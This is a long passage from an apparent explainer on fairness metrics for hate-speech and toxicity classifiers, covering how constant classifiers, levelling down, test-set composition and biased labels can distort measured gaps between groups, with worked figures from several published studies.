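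Subtracting the averages also removes part of the upward bias, since noise inflates both. Some bias remains because the inflation is larger for a model with small true gaps than for one with large gaps, and it also depends on the error rates. A useful check is to shuffle the group labels among the users many times and recalculate each model's score after each shuffle. Any link between group and mistakes is then accidental, so the mean of these scores estimates what a classifier whose mistakes are unrelated to group would get on the same test set.

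If the errors are independent across attributes and the error rates are those assumed for Portuguese, the standard error of the difference between two of the English averages would be about .012 without pairing. The CNN's lead of .015 over the logistic regression could then be due to chance, and the difference of .003 between the logistic regression and the RNN would be far too small to distinguish from chance. Pairing might show whether the CNN's lead is real, but it requires the individual predictions.

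Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false discovery. Four classifiers form six pairs, so with a 5% error rate per pair, the chance of at least one false difference can be as high as 30%. *evalci* corrects for all the pairs, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

If the interval includes zero, the comparison is inconclusive. To show that two models are about equally fair, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say .02, and then find that the whole interval lies between −.02 and .02.

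## When does a lower score mean a worse model?

A lower unfairness score means a worse model when the gap in error rates between groups has shrunk because the classifier makes more mistakes. The gap can disappear if the classifier performs equally badly on every group.

Three classifiers that ignore the content of the post all have a gap of zero:

| Classifier | FPR in every group | FNR in every group | Gap |
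|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flags a random 30% of posts | .30 | .70 | 0 |

(The third has small gaps in any particular test set, because of sampling noise.)

A platform can also lower the score of a working classifier by running it on fewer posts. In the earlier example of women's and men's posts, the FPRs were .10 and .05 and the FNRs .20 and .30, so SUM-ED was .15. If the platform leaves up a random half of the posts without checking them, the FPRs fall to .05 and .025 and the FNRs rise to .60 and .65. SUM-ED drops to .075, but the platform now misses 63% of hateful posts instead of 27%.

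In general, if the platform checks only a share *k* of posts, two things happen:

new gap = *k* × old gap

new balanced accuracy = .5 + *k* × (old balanced accuracy − .5)

Both shrink in proportion, until at *k* = 0 the gap is zero and the balanced accuracy is .5, the same as guessing.

Some useless classifiers do treat groups differently, though. A classifier that flags every post by a woman and no post by a man has a SUM-ED of 2, the maximum. If the same proportion of each group's posts is hateful, its flags carry no information about which posts are hateful.

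### BERT on English tweets

BERT, which had the lowest English average of Huang and colleagues' four classifiers, was also by far the worst at recognising hate. Lin and colleagues later fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on the same English tweets, with very different results:

| Classifier | AUC | FPED, age | FPED, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .920 | .104 | .056 |
| Convolutional neural network | .927 | .083 | .056 |
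| Recurrent neural network | .938 | .118 | .055 |
| BERT, Huang and colleagues | .581 | .012 | .009 |
| Multilingual BERT, Lin and colleagues | .932 | .098 | .050 |

The first BERT was close to a constant classifier. Its published accuracy (.705) and macro-F1 (.579) imply that it caught about a fifth of the hateful tweets and flagged at most about 2% of the harmless ones. Such a low false positive rate is enough to keep the gap between groups small. With two groups of equal size, the gap can't be more than twice the overall rate, so an overall rate of 2% limits it to .04, less than half the age gap of any of the first three classifiers.

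Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because its developers trained it on Wikipedia, whose long articles differ from tweets. But multilingual BERT also learned from Wikipedia. Poor fine-tuning seems a likelier cause. Lin and colleagues went through the training tweets ten times instead of four and used a higher learning rate. Once BERT could recognise hate, its age gap was eight times as large and its gender gap more than five times, about the same as the other classifiers' gaps. The low score therefore says nothing good about BERT as a type of model. (Lin and colleagues' term "false fairness" fits it well, although they used the term for a different model.)

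Weak classifiers don't always look fair. In Portuguese, BERT's AUC was .524, little better than random guessing, but its average SUM-ED was about .19, the highest of the four. The Portuguese test set has so few hateful tweets that chance may explain much of this result. Across all languages, Huang and colleagues found no significant relation between a classifier's performance and its fairness.

### Toxicity answers from 56 language models

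A larger set of examples comes from HELM, a public benchmark that publishes language models' raw answers. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, reanalysed the answers of 56 models to 2,000 online comments. Half of the comments mention Black people and half mention white people, and 29.4% of all the comments are toxic. Each model had to say whether a comment was toxic. The gap is the difference between the two halves' flag rates, in percentage points:

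| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Medium (July 2022) | 29.7% | 1.0 |
| RedPajama base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| RedPajama Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 |

Answering "toxic" every time would be right for 29.4% of the comments, so Cohere's model probably gave that answer almost always. A model that never flagged a comment would be right for the other 70.6%. Four models, including text-ada-001, had exactly that accuracy and a gap of 0.0, so they probably never flagged anything. Eleven of the 56 models had a gap of at most 1 point, and none of them had an accuracy above 70.6%.

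Kher and colleagues were not looking for useless models. They were testing ways to choose a model while it is already in use, and they rated each one by subtracting a weighted gap from its accuracy:

rating = accuracy − λ × gap

The weight λ (lambda) expresses how much accuracy the user would give up for a smaller gap. With λ at zero, the best model is RedPajama Instruct. Above about .13 it is Falcon, and above .30 it is one of the four models that seem to flag nothing. A user who considers a point of fairness worth only a third of a point of accuracy would therefore choose one of these four.

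The models are several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the rating would have the same problem with any set of candidates that includes a constant classifier. Part of the problem is the use of accuracy, since a model that never flags anything scores well when most comments are harmless. Balanced accuracy would give every constant classifier 50%, but the rating would still select one of them if λ were large enough.

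### Levelling down

A gap can also narrow in a classifier that still works, because the better-served group gets worse results. Researchers call this levelling down. Suppose a classifier catches 65% of attacks on women and 95% of attacks on men, and its replacement catches 50% and 60%. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 10, but for every 1,000 attacks on each group, the replacement misses 150 more on women and 350 more on men.

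Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) use these rates in *Fair Without Leveling Down* to criticise differential fairness, which is based on the ratio between the best and worst groups' rates. Differential fairness also gives the replacement the lower, and so fairer, score (.18 against .38). The researchers add that levelling down is easy to overlook when a test covers many intersectional groups. Most posts then belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so a change in those two groups' results hardly affects overall performance.

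Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, combines the size of the worst group's error rate with its relation to the best group's:

unfairness = α × worst group's error rate + (1 − α) × relative gap

relative gap = 1 − (best group's error rate ÷ worst group's error rate)

The weight α (alpha) runs from 0, where only the relative gap counts, to 1, where only the worst group's error rate counts. For the two classifiers in the example, the error rates are the shares of attacks missed:

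| α | Original (misses 35% and 5%) | Replacement (misses 50% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .86 | .20 |
| .50 | .60 | .35 |
| .75 | .48 | .43 |
| 1 | .35 | .50 |

The original classifier gets the better score only if α is above .81. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend .50 by default and .75 where protecting disadvantaged groups matters most, and they mention biased hate-speech detection as a reason for the higher value. At either setting, their definition penalises levelling down but still gives the better score to the levelled-down classifier in their own example.

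Their published scores also seem to be wrong. The printed formula lacks the "1 −" in the relative gap, so two groups with equal error rates would get the worst possible value. The worked example makes sense only with the "1 −", but the experimental results seem to omit it. On English tweets from the Twitter corpus, an ordinary classifier caught 96% of the hate from one group of authors and 77% from another. The study gives this classifier a score of .20 at α = .50, which matches the printed formula, while the corrected formula gives .53.

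The groups' own rates do not depend on the formula, and they show how a gap in one kind of error can shrink at the expense of the other. Here are three results for groups that combine the authors' age, gender, country and ethnicity:

| Method | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | Differential fairness | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .18 | .47 | .44 | .81 |
| Adversarial training | .18 | .46 | .42 | .80 |
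| INLP | .18 | .38 | .28 | .67 |

INLP repeatedly finds and removes patterns in the model's representation of a text that reveal the author's attributes. It has the best fairness score, and it doesn't seem to flag any group's harmless tweets more often. But balanced accuracy fell from .81 to .67. If the overall false positive rate did not rise, the share of hateful tweets INLP caught must have fallen by at least 28 percentage points, which a fairness score based on false positives does not measure.

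The deletion reduced the difference between the highest and lowest FPR less than skipping posts at random would have for the same drop in balanced accuracy. Leaving a random 45% or so of tweets unchecked would lower balanced accuracy from .81 to .67 and shrink the FPR difference from .29 to .16. INLP shrank it to .20. The comparison is rough because INLP's highest FPR varied a lot over the five training runs (.38 ± .18).

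### Comparing models at the same performance

The simplest protection is to compare gaps only between classifiers that perform about equally well, or flag about equally many posts. Suppose women and men each write 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful, and a platform is choosing between two invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Posts flagged | TPR | FPR, women | FPR, men | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
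| A | 20% | .64 | .12 | .06 | .06 |
| B, usual threshold | 8% | .32 | .03 | .01 | .02 |
| B, lower threshold | 20% | .60 | .15 | .05 | .10 |

At its usual threshold, model B seems three times as fair as model A. But when both flag 20% of posts, B has the larger gap between groups and catches less hate speech. Comparing models at the same flag rate suits a platform whose reviewers can check a fixed number of posts per day.

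It does not detect useless classifiers, however. A classifier that flags a random 20% of posts would match A's flag rate and have no gap, so the comparison has to include the TPR. The comparison also requires graded scores, because without them there is no threshold to move.

Comparing models at similar accuracy works badly when hate is rare. Delaney and colleagues compared their OxonFair toolkit with other debiasing methods on the Twitter corpus, probably using the Polish tweets, with tweets grouped by their authors' gender. One method, which penalised differences in the TPR during training, cut the TPR gap from 21.4 to 13.2 points and barely changed accuracy (89.8% to 89.1%). But the F1 score for hate fell from 40.8 to 32.0, and the published figures imply that the classifier caught only about 20% of the hateful tweets, down from 28%. A version of OxonFair tuned for F1 was five points less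 accurate than ordinary BERT, but it had a higher F1 (44.6) and a TPR gap of 2.1 points.

Balanced accuracy is a better basis for comparison here, and the formula for skipping posts provides a minimum standard. A debiasing method that lowers balanced accuracy should at least shrink the gap more than skipping random posts would:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | TPR gap | Gap from skipping posts, at the same balanced accuracy |
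|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 63.2% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Penalty on flag-rate gap | 61.7% | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Penalty on TPR gap | 59.6% | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Dropout (disabling random parts of the network in training) | 59.8% | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| OxonFair, tuned for accuracy | 60.7% | 8.5 | 17.3 |

Only OxonFair does much better than random skipping. The other three methods beat random skipping by one to three points, which could easily be noise in a test with so few hateful tweets.

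Equal overall performance still does not prevent levelling down, because one group's gain can offset another's loss. Delaney and colleagues suggest a more direct safeguard: require a minimum TPR in every group, then compare accuracy. They tried this on 26 attributes of celebrity photos, such as hair colour, with women and men as the groups. With a minimum TPR of 90%, accuracy was 81.8% for OxonFair, 77.6% for an ordinary model and 75.2% for an adversarially debiased one. A moderation platform could set a minimum TPR for each target group and a maximum FPR for each author group. In a small group, though, a few posts could decide whether a classifier passes.

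### The whole curve

Many debiasing methods have a setting that controls how much performance they give up for fairness. In INLP, for example, this setting is the number of deletions. If a researcher compares only one version of each method, the result depends on which versions they pick.

Han and colleagues measured this effect on a task outside moderation, predicting people's professions from online biographies. They divided people into four groups by gender and economic status. They compared INLP with three kinds of adversarial training (ADV, DADV and A-ADV), in which the model is trained to make a person's group harder to predict for a second model trained to predict it.

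They converted the combined TPR gap into a fairness score, where 1 means no gap, and measured how far each version was from perfection:

distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²]

The ordinary model's accuracy of 82% and fairness of 58% put it at a distance of about .46. The researchers then picked one version of each method by seven rules, using separate development data so that luck on the test set would not affect the choice. These are the distances on the test set, multiplied by 100, with the best in bold:

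| Rule for picking a version | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
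| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method wins under at least one rule. INLP is best when the researcher picks the most accurate version and worst when the researcher picks the fairest. The last two rules loosely match accuracy, but a different method wins under each.

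INLP's score of 70.2 probably comes from a classifier that gives almost everyone the same label. In the sample that Kher and colleagues drew from the same dataset, 30% of the people were professors. A model that called everyone in that sample a professor would be perfectly fair and 30% accurate, which would put it at a distance of .70, about the same as INLP.

To avoid picking a single version, researchers can plot accuracy against fairness for every setting and keep only the versions that no other version beats on both. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, it is better whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, as they did here, the better method depends on how much accuracy the user will give up for fairness.

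Han and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, and a larger area is better. DADV has the largest area (44.5), followed by A-ADV (44.0), ADV (43.6) and INLP (39.8). The area doesn't depend on a selection rule, but it includes versions that nobody would use, such as one that gives nearly the same output for every input. They therefore also propose a partial area, which covers only the part of the curve with acceptable accuracy or fairness. Someone has to choose the limit for what is acceptable, and a different limit could change which method ranks first.

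The area also has the same problems as the fairness score on one of its axes. Measuring FPR gaps instead of TPR gaps, or combining the groups differently, would produce a different curve. DADV's half-point lead over A-ADV has no margin of error, so it may disappear if the models are retrained. Drawing a curve also requires many versions of each model. A customer comparing two finished moderation services that return only yes-or-no answers has one point for each. If one service is more accurate and the other has the smaller gap, the customer can't tell from those two points which is better.

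## Does the gap come from the classifier or from the test?

The gap can come from either. Groups' posts differ in topic, wording and the share that is hateful. A classifier may therefore make more mistakes for one group even if it treats each kind of post consistently.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an open toxicity model called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The mean toxicity scores were .279 and .148. Ghimire concludes that the model is biased, but the tweets have no toxicity labels, and two quite different explanations would produce the same means. The other figures in this table are invented:

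| | Toxic tweets | Mean score, toxic | Mean score, harmless | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 13.1% | .80 | .05 | .148 |
| African American English, if more tweets are toxic | 30.5% | .80 | .05 | .279 |
| African American English, if the model is harsher | 13.1% | .80 | .20 | .279 |

Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for African American English at nearly every threshold. But Ghimire acknowledges that this calculation treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless. The results are therefore flag rates, which rise with the share of toxic tweets.

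Comparing two versions of one sentence avoids this problem. In Ghimire's demonstration tool, toxic-bert gives a score of .68 to a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, and .90 when the man is Muslim. Only the religion differs, so it must cause the difference in scores. But a single pair can't show how often this happens.

### The same classifier on different posts

Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, tested four commercial moderation services on four datasets, each half toxic and half harmless. These are the results for Amazon Comprehend:

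| Dataset | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| ToxiGen | 7.2% | 52.0% |
| MegaSpeech | 10.4% | 43.9% |
| HateXplain | 46.3% | 20.0% |

Every row tests the same service. If the hateful posts about one group resembled ToxiGen's and those about another resembled Jigsaw's, the service would have an FNR gap of 44 percentage points even if the group mentioned had no effect on its output. The researchers suspect that Amazon trained the service on the Jigsaw comments, which would make that dataset unusually easy for it.

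The mix of easy and difficult posts may also explain only part of a gap. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts that contain a reclaimed slur, whichever group they are about. It flags 4% of the other harmless posts about group A and 2% of those about group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts with a reclaimed slur | 20% | 5% | |
| FPR | .112 | .039 | .073 |
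| FPR if 12.5% of both groups' posts had a slur | .085 | .068 | .018 |

About three quarters of the gap comes from the mix of posts, and the rest comes from the classifier treating similar posts differently. To make this calculation, a researcher needs to know which features make a post difficult and have enough posts of each kind for every group.

Test sets can also be unrepresentative because one person wrote most of the examples in a category. Hartmann and colleagues, in their 2025 audit, cite a finding that in one hate-speech dataset, one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier's FNR for sexism on that dataset would largely measure how well the classifier recognises one person's style.

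### The same sentence about seven groups

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) proposed a more controlled kind of test. They argued that ordinary test data can exaggerate how well a classifier will work elsewhere, because hate-speech datasets have gaps and biases. They wrote 29 functional tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. Each test covers one kind of expression, such as hate that uses profanity or a reply that quotes hate to oppose it.

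*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, from November 2026, uses HateCheck to separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of the wording. The suite has 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that are identical for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, the researchers gave four language models the resulting 2,947 sentences and the rest of the suite, and asked for a label and a short reason.

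For each template, they subtracted the other six groups' average error from the group's own error, and then averaged over the templates:

excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a template has seven versions, one per group, and the model misses the hateful sentence when it is about women or immigrants but catches the other five versions. The template then contributes 1 − 1/6, or .83, to the excess error for women and for immigrants, and 0 − 2/6, or −.33, to the excess error for each of the other groups.

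The seven values always add up to zero. Excess error is 7/6 of the signed distance between a group's error rate and the overall rate, the same distance that FPED and FNED add up. It therefore shares their weakness: a model that flags nothing has no excess error for any group.

These are the main results for hateful sentences, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess FNR, women | Excess FNR, immigrants |
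|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | .966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | .965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | .959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | .953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

All four models would pass an ordinary accuracy check, and the least accurate one treats women most evenly. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women and 15 of those about immigrants. The published gaps imply that it missed only three about the other five groups combined. (A caption in the study gives the number of hateful templates as 96, but the gaps match 325.)

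The reasons the models gave suggest why, though they may not be what produced the answers. For 22 of the 30 templates about women that it missed, Hy4 described the sentence as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. GLM called a threat to murder "that woman" a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but called the same threat against a trans person hateful.

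The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess FNR for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, so they conclude that the definition leaves the gap intact. But DeepSeek missed 9 sentences about women instead of 16, and the interval for its change runs from a 4.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase, so the definition may well have helped.

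The definition clearly widened the gap for immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess false negative rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of the reasons Hy4 gave mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

### Where the false positives went

False positives gave a different result. GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, a rate of 10.4%, and eight of the 13 contained a reclaimed slur. HateCheck includes harmless statements with reclaimed slurs for only some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, GLM's excess FPR for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. No other group had a raw rate above 3.6%, so the original gap was at least 6.8 points, and about half of it or less remained. The remaining gap amounts to three or four sentences. Most of the other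 false-positive gaps shrank towards zero.

The original gap can still cause harm. If Black users' posts contain more reclaimed slurs than other people's, a platform that uses GLM will delete more of their harmless posts, even if the word "Black" has no effect.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested for this weakness on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers compared these judgements with the answers of four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −.10 to .30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, it was negative for nearly every system and .04 at best.

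WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not for social media posts. Several of the other systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, but a moderation service that receives only the text can't check this. Because each slur appears in different posts, the poor result for one slur may partly reflect the posts chosen. For example, just over half of the posts with the anti-Black slur came from Twitter, compared with 28% of those with the slur for women.

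### What templates leave out

The identity-swap study's controlled comparison excludes 132 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a group, because those 132 don't exist in the same form for all seven groups. Most of them contain reclaimed slurs or words that only look like slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* omits both kinds of sentence because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents. A model that handles reclaimed slurs badly can therefore look fairer on the multilingual suite than on the original.

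HateCheck also leaves out dialects and implicit hate (hate that relies on insinuation or stereotypes instead of slurs). Its sentences are short, and the number of templates of each kind doesn't reflect how often people write sentences of that kind. A gap of 8.3 points on the templates therefore doesn't estimate the gap on a platform.

Swapping a group's name can also change what a sentence means. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. Classifying the threat against a woman as personal may therefore be less inconsistent than it looks. But this can't explain all the misses, because Hy4 also missed a sentence calling women in general sickening.

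The study's intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from resampling the templates as if they were independent. Some templates are respelled versions of others, and when Hy4 missed a sentence, it tended to miss the respelled version too (correlation .55). Nine of its 32 misses about women in the full suite were such respellings. Treating tweets by one user as independent ignores the same kind of correlation.

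### Language models on real posts

In a September 2026 study, Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on 13,320 real posts, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten target groups. The share of hateful posts is therefore the same for every group, but the posts' wording and difficulty differ between groups.

The study reports precision instead of the FPR. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, one can be calculated from the other:

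FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Averaged over the eight models, the results for five of the groups are:

| Target | AUC | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | .69 | 21% | 54% |
| Christians | .67 | 46% | 32% |
| Muslims | .59 | 47% | 41% |
| Black people | .58 | 38% | 51% |
| Women | .57 | 46% | 45% |

LGBTQ+ people are the best or the worst served of the ten groups, depending on which error one counts. The models have the highest AUC on posts about them and miss the smallest share of hate against them, but also flag more than half of the harmless posts about them, the highest share for any group.

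Each of the eight models has its lowest AUC on posts about either women or Black people. The models may share a weakness, but they were also all tested on the same posts, and the posts about these groups may be harder to classify or less reliably labeled. Debevc and colleagues describe their results as a test of sensitivity, not a complete fairness audit, and say that claims about causes would need matched examples.

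No model's AUC exceeds .77 for any group, whereas all four models in the identity-swap study had a balanced accuracy above .95. The two studies used different models, and the ones Debevc and colleagues tested are small (1 to 32 billion parameters), but HateCheck's sentences are probably much easier to classify than real posts.

### Do the studies agree on who is worst served?

They agree more about false positives than about missed hate:

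| Study | Hate missed most often | Harmless posts flagged most often |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Sentence, Different Construct* | Women; also immigrants for one model | Black people for one model |
| Debevc and colleagues | Muslims, women, Christians | LGBTQ+ people, Black people |
| Hartmann and colleagues (four services) | Disabled, Asian and Latinx people | People of colour, LGBTQ+ people |
| Hartmann and colleagues (five services) | LGBTQIA+ people, for implicit hate | Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people |

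In the three studies where the posts vary between groups, classifiers flag too many harmless posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Most of this pattern disappears in the study that keeps the wording the same for every group. Much of the pattern may come from the kinds of posts that mention these groups, though the studies also tested different systems.

The audit of four services also included a swap test, and its results partly contradict that explanation. Hartmann and colleagues replaced majority terms with minority ones in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from MegaSpeech. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores in every sample and for every service, but most effects were small, so they may change few classifications.

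They also conclude that services have mostly corrected their bias against women, but their swap test checks whether mentioning women raises the toxicity score. A word that lowers the score or leaves it unchanged passes this test, even though classifiers miss attacks when the score is too low. The conclusion may therefore be consistent with the two studies in which models miss hate against women.

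The results differ most for hate against LGBTQ+ people. The language models missed less of it than of hate against any other group. The commercial services in the larger audit did especially badly on it, but that finding concerns implicit hate, so both results may be right.

### When the labels share the classifier's bias

All these error rates are calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose groups A and B each write 100 harmless posts, and a classifier flags 20 of group A's posts and 5 of group B's. The true FPRs are .20 and .05. If annotators wrongly label the same 20 posts by group A as hateful, the flags count as correct. Group A's measured FPR is then 0 out of 80, and the classifier appears to be biased against group B. A classifier that didn't flag those 20 posts would be penalised for missing hateful posts.

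Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of such bias in two widely used collections of tweets. In one, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of .42 with the label "offensive". In the other, the correlation with "abusive" was .35. They then trained a classifier on each collection. These are the results for the first:

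| Dialect | Accuracy | Inoffensive tweets flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier is more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly flags 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Both can be true because few of the dialect's tweets were labeled inoffensive. The classifier's total error rate for the dialect was 5.7%, so tweets with labels other than "offensive" made up at most 12% of the dialect's tweets (.057 ÷ .463). The collection's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech list, which probably brought in many tweets with reclaimed slurs.

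If some of the "offensive" labels are wrong, even the 46.3% rate is probably too low, just as group A's measured FPR is in the example.

Sap and colleagues also applied the classifier to tweets by people who had reported their own race. On average, it gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Using self-reported race avoids guessing it from the tweets, but these tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison has the same limit as Ghimire's. Sap and colleagues say they assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect.

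Their experiment with annotators gives stronger evidence about labels because it kept the tweets the same. Workers judged 1,351 tweets, some after being told a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Without this information, they answered "yes" for 42.5% of the African American English tweets when asked whether anyone could find them offensive. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they also considered race. This shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

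Some disagreements instead come from the definition of hate speech. All four models in the identity-swap study misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the models classified an insult or threat as hateful, while HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. A platform that bans all personal abuse would count those flags as correct.

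### Whose judgements should count?

One possible remedy is to have people from the groups concerned rate the comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of 25,500 news comments from three pools of American annotators: one African American, one LGBTQ, and one that was neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings.

The overall differences were small. The third pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. African American annotators were slightly more likely to see identity attacks but slightly less likely to see insults.

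The pools disagree more on individual comments than they do on average, and the disagreements go in both directions. For about 12% of the comments, the average ratings of the African American pool and the third pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 50% of those on which the pools agreed exactly. Four out of five annotators in the third pool called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none in the LGBTQ pool did.

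The researchers also trained a classifier on each pool's labels and measured its AUC:

| Test set | Third pool's labels | LGBTQ pool's labels | African American pool's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | .746 | .792 | .709 |
| Civil Comments | .903 | .869 | .914 |

The ranking of the pools reverses between the two test sets, so this experiment doesn't identify one pool as the best source of labels. The classifier trained on the African American pool's labels also did worse than the third pool's on harmless sentences with the words "gay" and "queer", so using annotators from one minority doesn't necessarily protect another from classifier errors.

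*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used a much larger set of annotators, 16,221 Americans who had judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, women were slightly more likely than men to want removal (a probability of .33 versus .30), and Asian (.39), Black (.35) and Hispanic (.33) annotators were all more likely to want it than white annotators.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one randomly chosen member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They measured how much this reduced the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as judged by each group. When the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black and lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) users saw the smallest reductions even when the team matched the US population. Under this basic rule, the reduction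 for LGB users matched that for others only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team.

Part of this effect may come from using the same person's rating twice. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a moderator from a small group may be the only member of that group who rated it. That person's rating can then determine both whether the comment stays and how toxic the group is measured as finding it. Chen and Lee also simulated panels using estimated judgements for comments that people had not rated, which should reduce this problem, and the pattern persisted.

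The simulation measures protection from comments that people find toxic, but not the harm to people whose posts are wrongly removed, so it doesn't conflict with Sap and colleagues' findings. Black readers may want more attacks removed while Black authors have too many harmless posts flagged.

### What natural and controlled tests can establish

A test on natural posts estimates which groups a classifier's mistakes affect most, if the posts resemble those on the platform and the labels are trustworthy. The estimate includes the effects of dialect, reclaimed slurs and topic, because users experience all of them. But it can't show why one group's error rate is higher.

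A controlled test can show that changing the group named in a sentence changes the classifier's decision. It also depends less on correct labels. If the classifier flags a sentence about one group but not the same sentence about another, and both versions deserve the same label, at least one decision is wrong. A researcher needs the correct label only to tell which one. However, the result applies only to the sentences tested and does not estimate how many people the inconsistency affects.

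Swapping names can test for gaps between the groups that posts are about, but not between groups of authors. A classifier that receives only the text gives identical posts identical scores, whoever wrote them, so any gap between groups of authors must come from differences in what they write or in how annotators label it. The closest controlled test is to express the same thought in two dialects. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an equivalent sentence in African American English at 95%. Someone who knows both dialects has to judge whether the two sentences are equivalent.

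The right remedy depends on the cause. Making GLM ignore the word "Black" could correct at most five of its 13 false positives about Black people. GLM would have to recognise when a slur is reclaimed to correct the other eight.
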